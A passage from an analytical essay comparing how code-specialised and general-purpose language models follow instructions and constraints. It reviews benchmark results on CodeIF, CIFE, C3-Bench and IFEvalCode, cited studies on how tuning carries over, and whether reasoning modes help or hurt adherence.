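Scores also varied widely between test points. On SAFIM, the model scored 37.4% after 40% of the second set, 50.9% after 80%, and 45.3% at the end. SAFIM has 17,720 problems, so the choice of problems would account for less than half a point of variation. The gaps of one or two points between the 7B and 14B siblings on CodeIF could therefore depend on when Alibaba stopped training.

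### Whether tuning on code carries over

Code-specialised chat models can usually answer a request for a recipe, even when their instruction data is nearly all about code. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* that this takes little training. They tuned the base model Llama-2-7B solely on 374 short requests for Python code, then tested it on general requests.

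An LLM judge compared the model's answers with those of a copy tuned on about 1,000 varied examples. A win rate of 50% would mean the two were equally good.

| Tuning data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python snippets | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School maths | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

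When someone asked how the US states got their names, the chess-tuned model output a game of chess, while the Python-tuned model gave a state-by-state answer in plain English, though some of the origins were made up.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a base model has already learned which answers suit which instructions. Given an instruction, the base Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right answer than to an answer to some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned version. Tuning on answers without their instructions still produced a 43.3% win rate.

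They even got a 24.4% win rate without any training, by adjusting the base model's word probabilities with three handwritten rules:

$$p(w\mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)$$

For each possible next token w after the text x, the formula multiplies the base model's probability by a second probability, set by the rules. The rules make the answer more likely to end as it gets longer, discourage repetition, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens. They are the same for every request, so everything that makes an answer relevant to its request must come from the base model.

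This helps explain how a code-specialised model can serve as a general assistant, but it doesn't explain how well the model follows constraints. The judge rewarded helpful answers, and a fixed set of rules like these could not make a model obey a 50-word limit in one prompt and a ban on commas in the next. Giving a relevant answer may take little tuning, but meeting every detail of a request takes much more.

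Formatting habits also carried over poorly to other kinds of request. The maths-tuned model used the format of its training answers when a request resembled a maths problem. On most other requests, the only trace of that format was an ending with four hash signs and a whole number. Similarly, a model trained to be exact about code may not be exact about prose. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fits this pattern, since it falls well behind its general-purpose counterpart only on rules about prose. Zhang and colleagues also got gains from adding general examples to a narrow training set, which is consistent with this explanation.

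Evidence from models' internal activity also suggests that skill at following one kind of rule need not transfer to another. In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) studied three instruction-tuned models on nine tasks using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from that activity. They found evidence against a universal mechanism for following instructions, and describe the ability instead as "skillful coordination of diverse linguistic capabilities". If they are right, there may be no general instruction-following ability that code training could strengthen or weaken as a whole. That would fit the pattern that the general model does better on some types of rule and its code-specialised sibling does better on others.

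Instruction-tuned generalists can also give worse answers when they follow a constraint. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) banned a single punctuation mark or common word and found that the models' answers became 14 to 48% less comprehensive. LLM judges preferred the unrestricted answers in 77 to 100% of comparisons. The restricted answers would still get full marks on IFEval, so a generalist's higher IFEval score doesn't guarantee that its answers remain useful under the constraint.

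### Reasoning as a rival explanation

Developers now train many models to write out their reasoning before they answer. Most of the code-specialised models in these comparisons came out before this was common, so some of the advantage of newer general models could come from this training rather than from broader instruction data.

Reasoning appears to help on CIFE. When Gunnu and colleagues switched it on for Granite-3.3-8B, the model's CSR rose from 0.393 to 0.449, a gain of 2.5 standard errors.

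Gunnu and colleagues also report that o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored well above GPT-4o. They conclude that reasoning can matter more than size, citing about 3.8 billion parameters for o3-mini and 175 billion for GPT-4o. OpenAI has published neither figure, and the two models also differ in age and training, so the Granite comparison is better evidence.

OpenAI's models show a similar difference in *C3-Bench*, but mainly for one type of instruction. The reasoning model o1 followed instructions about the amount of code 59.6% of the time, compared with 24.1% for GPT-4o. The two were close on instructions about method (62.9% and 59.6%). Planning ahead obviously helps when an answer must have exactly four lines, but it isn't essential, since the specially trained 1.5B coder, which doesn't plan ahead, did better than o1.

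IFEvalCode seems to show the opposite effect. These are Yang and colleagues' scores for Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off and on, in per cent:

| Measure | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, English prompts | 25.6 | 29.6 |
| Adherence, English prompts | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| Adherence in PHP | 20.0 | 4.0 |
| Adherence in Shell | 53.0 | 17.0 |
| Adherence, average of the other six languages | 17.0 | 19.0 |
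| Correctness, Chinese prompts | 26.0 | 24.4 |
| Adherence, Chinese prompts | 23.6 | 7.2 |

With English prompts, the whole loss in adherence came from PHP and Shell. In the other six programming languages, adherence rose slightly on average. The PHP and Shell programs still passed the correctness tests more often with reasoning on (43% against 36% in PHP, and 24% against 18% in Shell). With Chinese prompts, adherence fell in every programming language.

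Reasoning could itself cause a model to violate constraints. Long reasoning separates the rules from the final code, and a model that reasons mainly about passing tests may use loops despite being told not to. Reaching the output limit is a less likely cause, because incomplete code would also fail the correctness tests.

The checks may also have examined the wrong text. A model that reasons may write several drafts before its final code. If a check includes those drafts, the reply can fail a rule such as "use no for-loops" or "write at most 20 lines" even though the final code obeys it. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they separated the code from the rest of the reply.

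The results for the largest model make a fault of this kind more likely. With Chinese prompts and reasoning on, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote correct code for 31.7% of problems but met the constraints on only 2.6%. The 0.6-billion-parameter version, with reasoning off, met them on 14.2%. It seems unlikely that reasoning made the larger model meet the constraints less often than one almost 400 times smaller. Many of its replies evidently contained code that passed the correctness tests, so the problem may lie in what the adherence checks received.

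An LLM judge scores CIFE, and it can ignore a passage of reasoning more easily than IFEvalCode's short check functions can. This difference in marking may be why the two benchmarks give different results on reasoning. Rerunning IFEvalCode's check functions on only the final code from each reply would largely show whether it is.

With its reasoning mode switched off, Qwen3 follows constraints more often than Qwen2.5-Coder on IFEvalCode, so that mode can't explain the lead. Reasoning training might still have contributed, since the same trained model answers in both modes.
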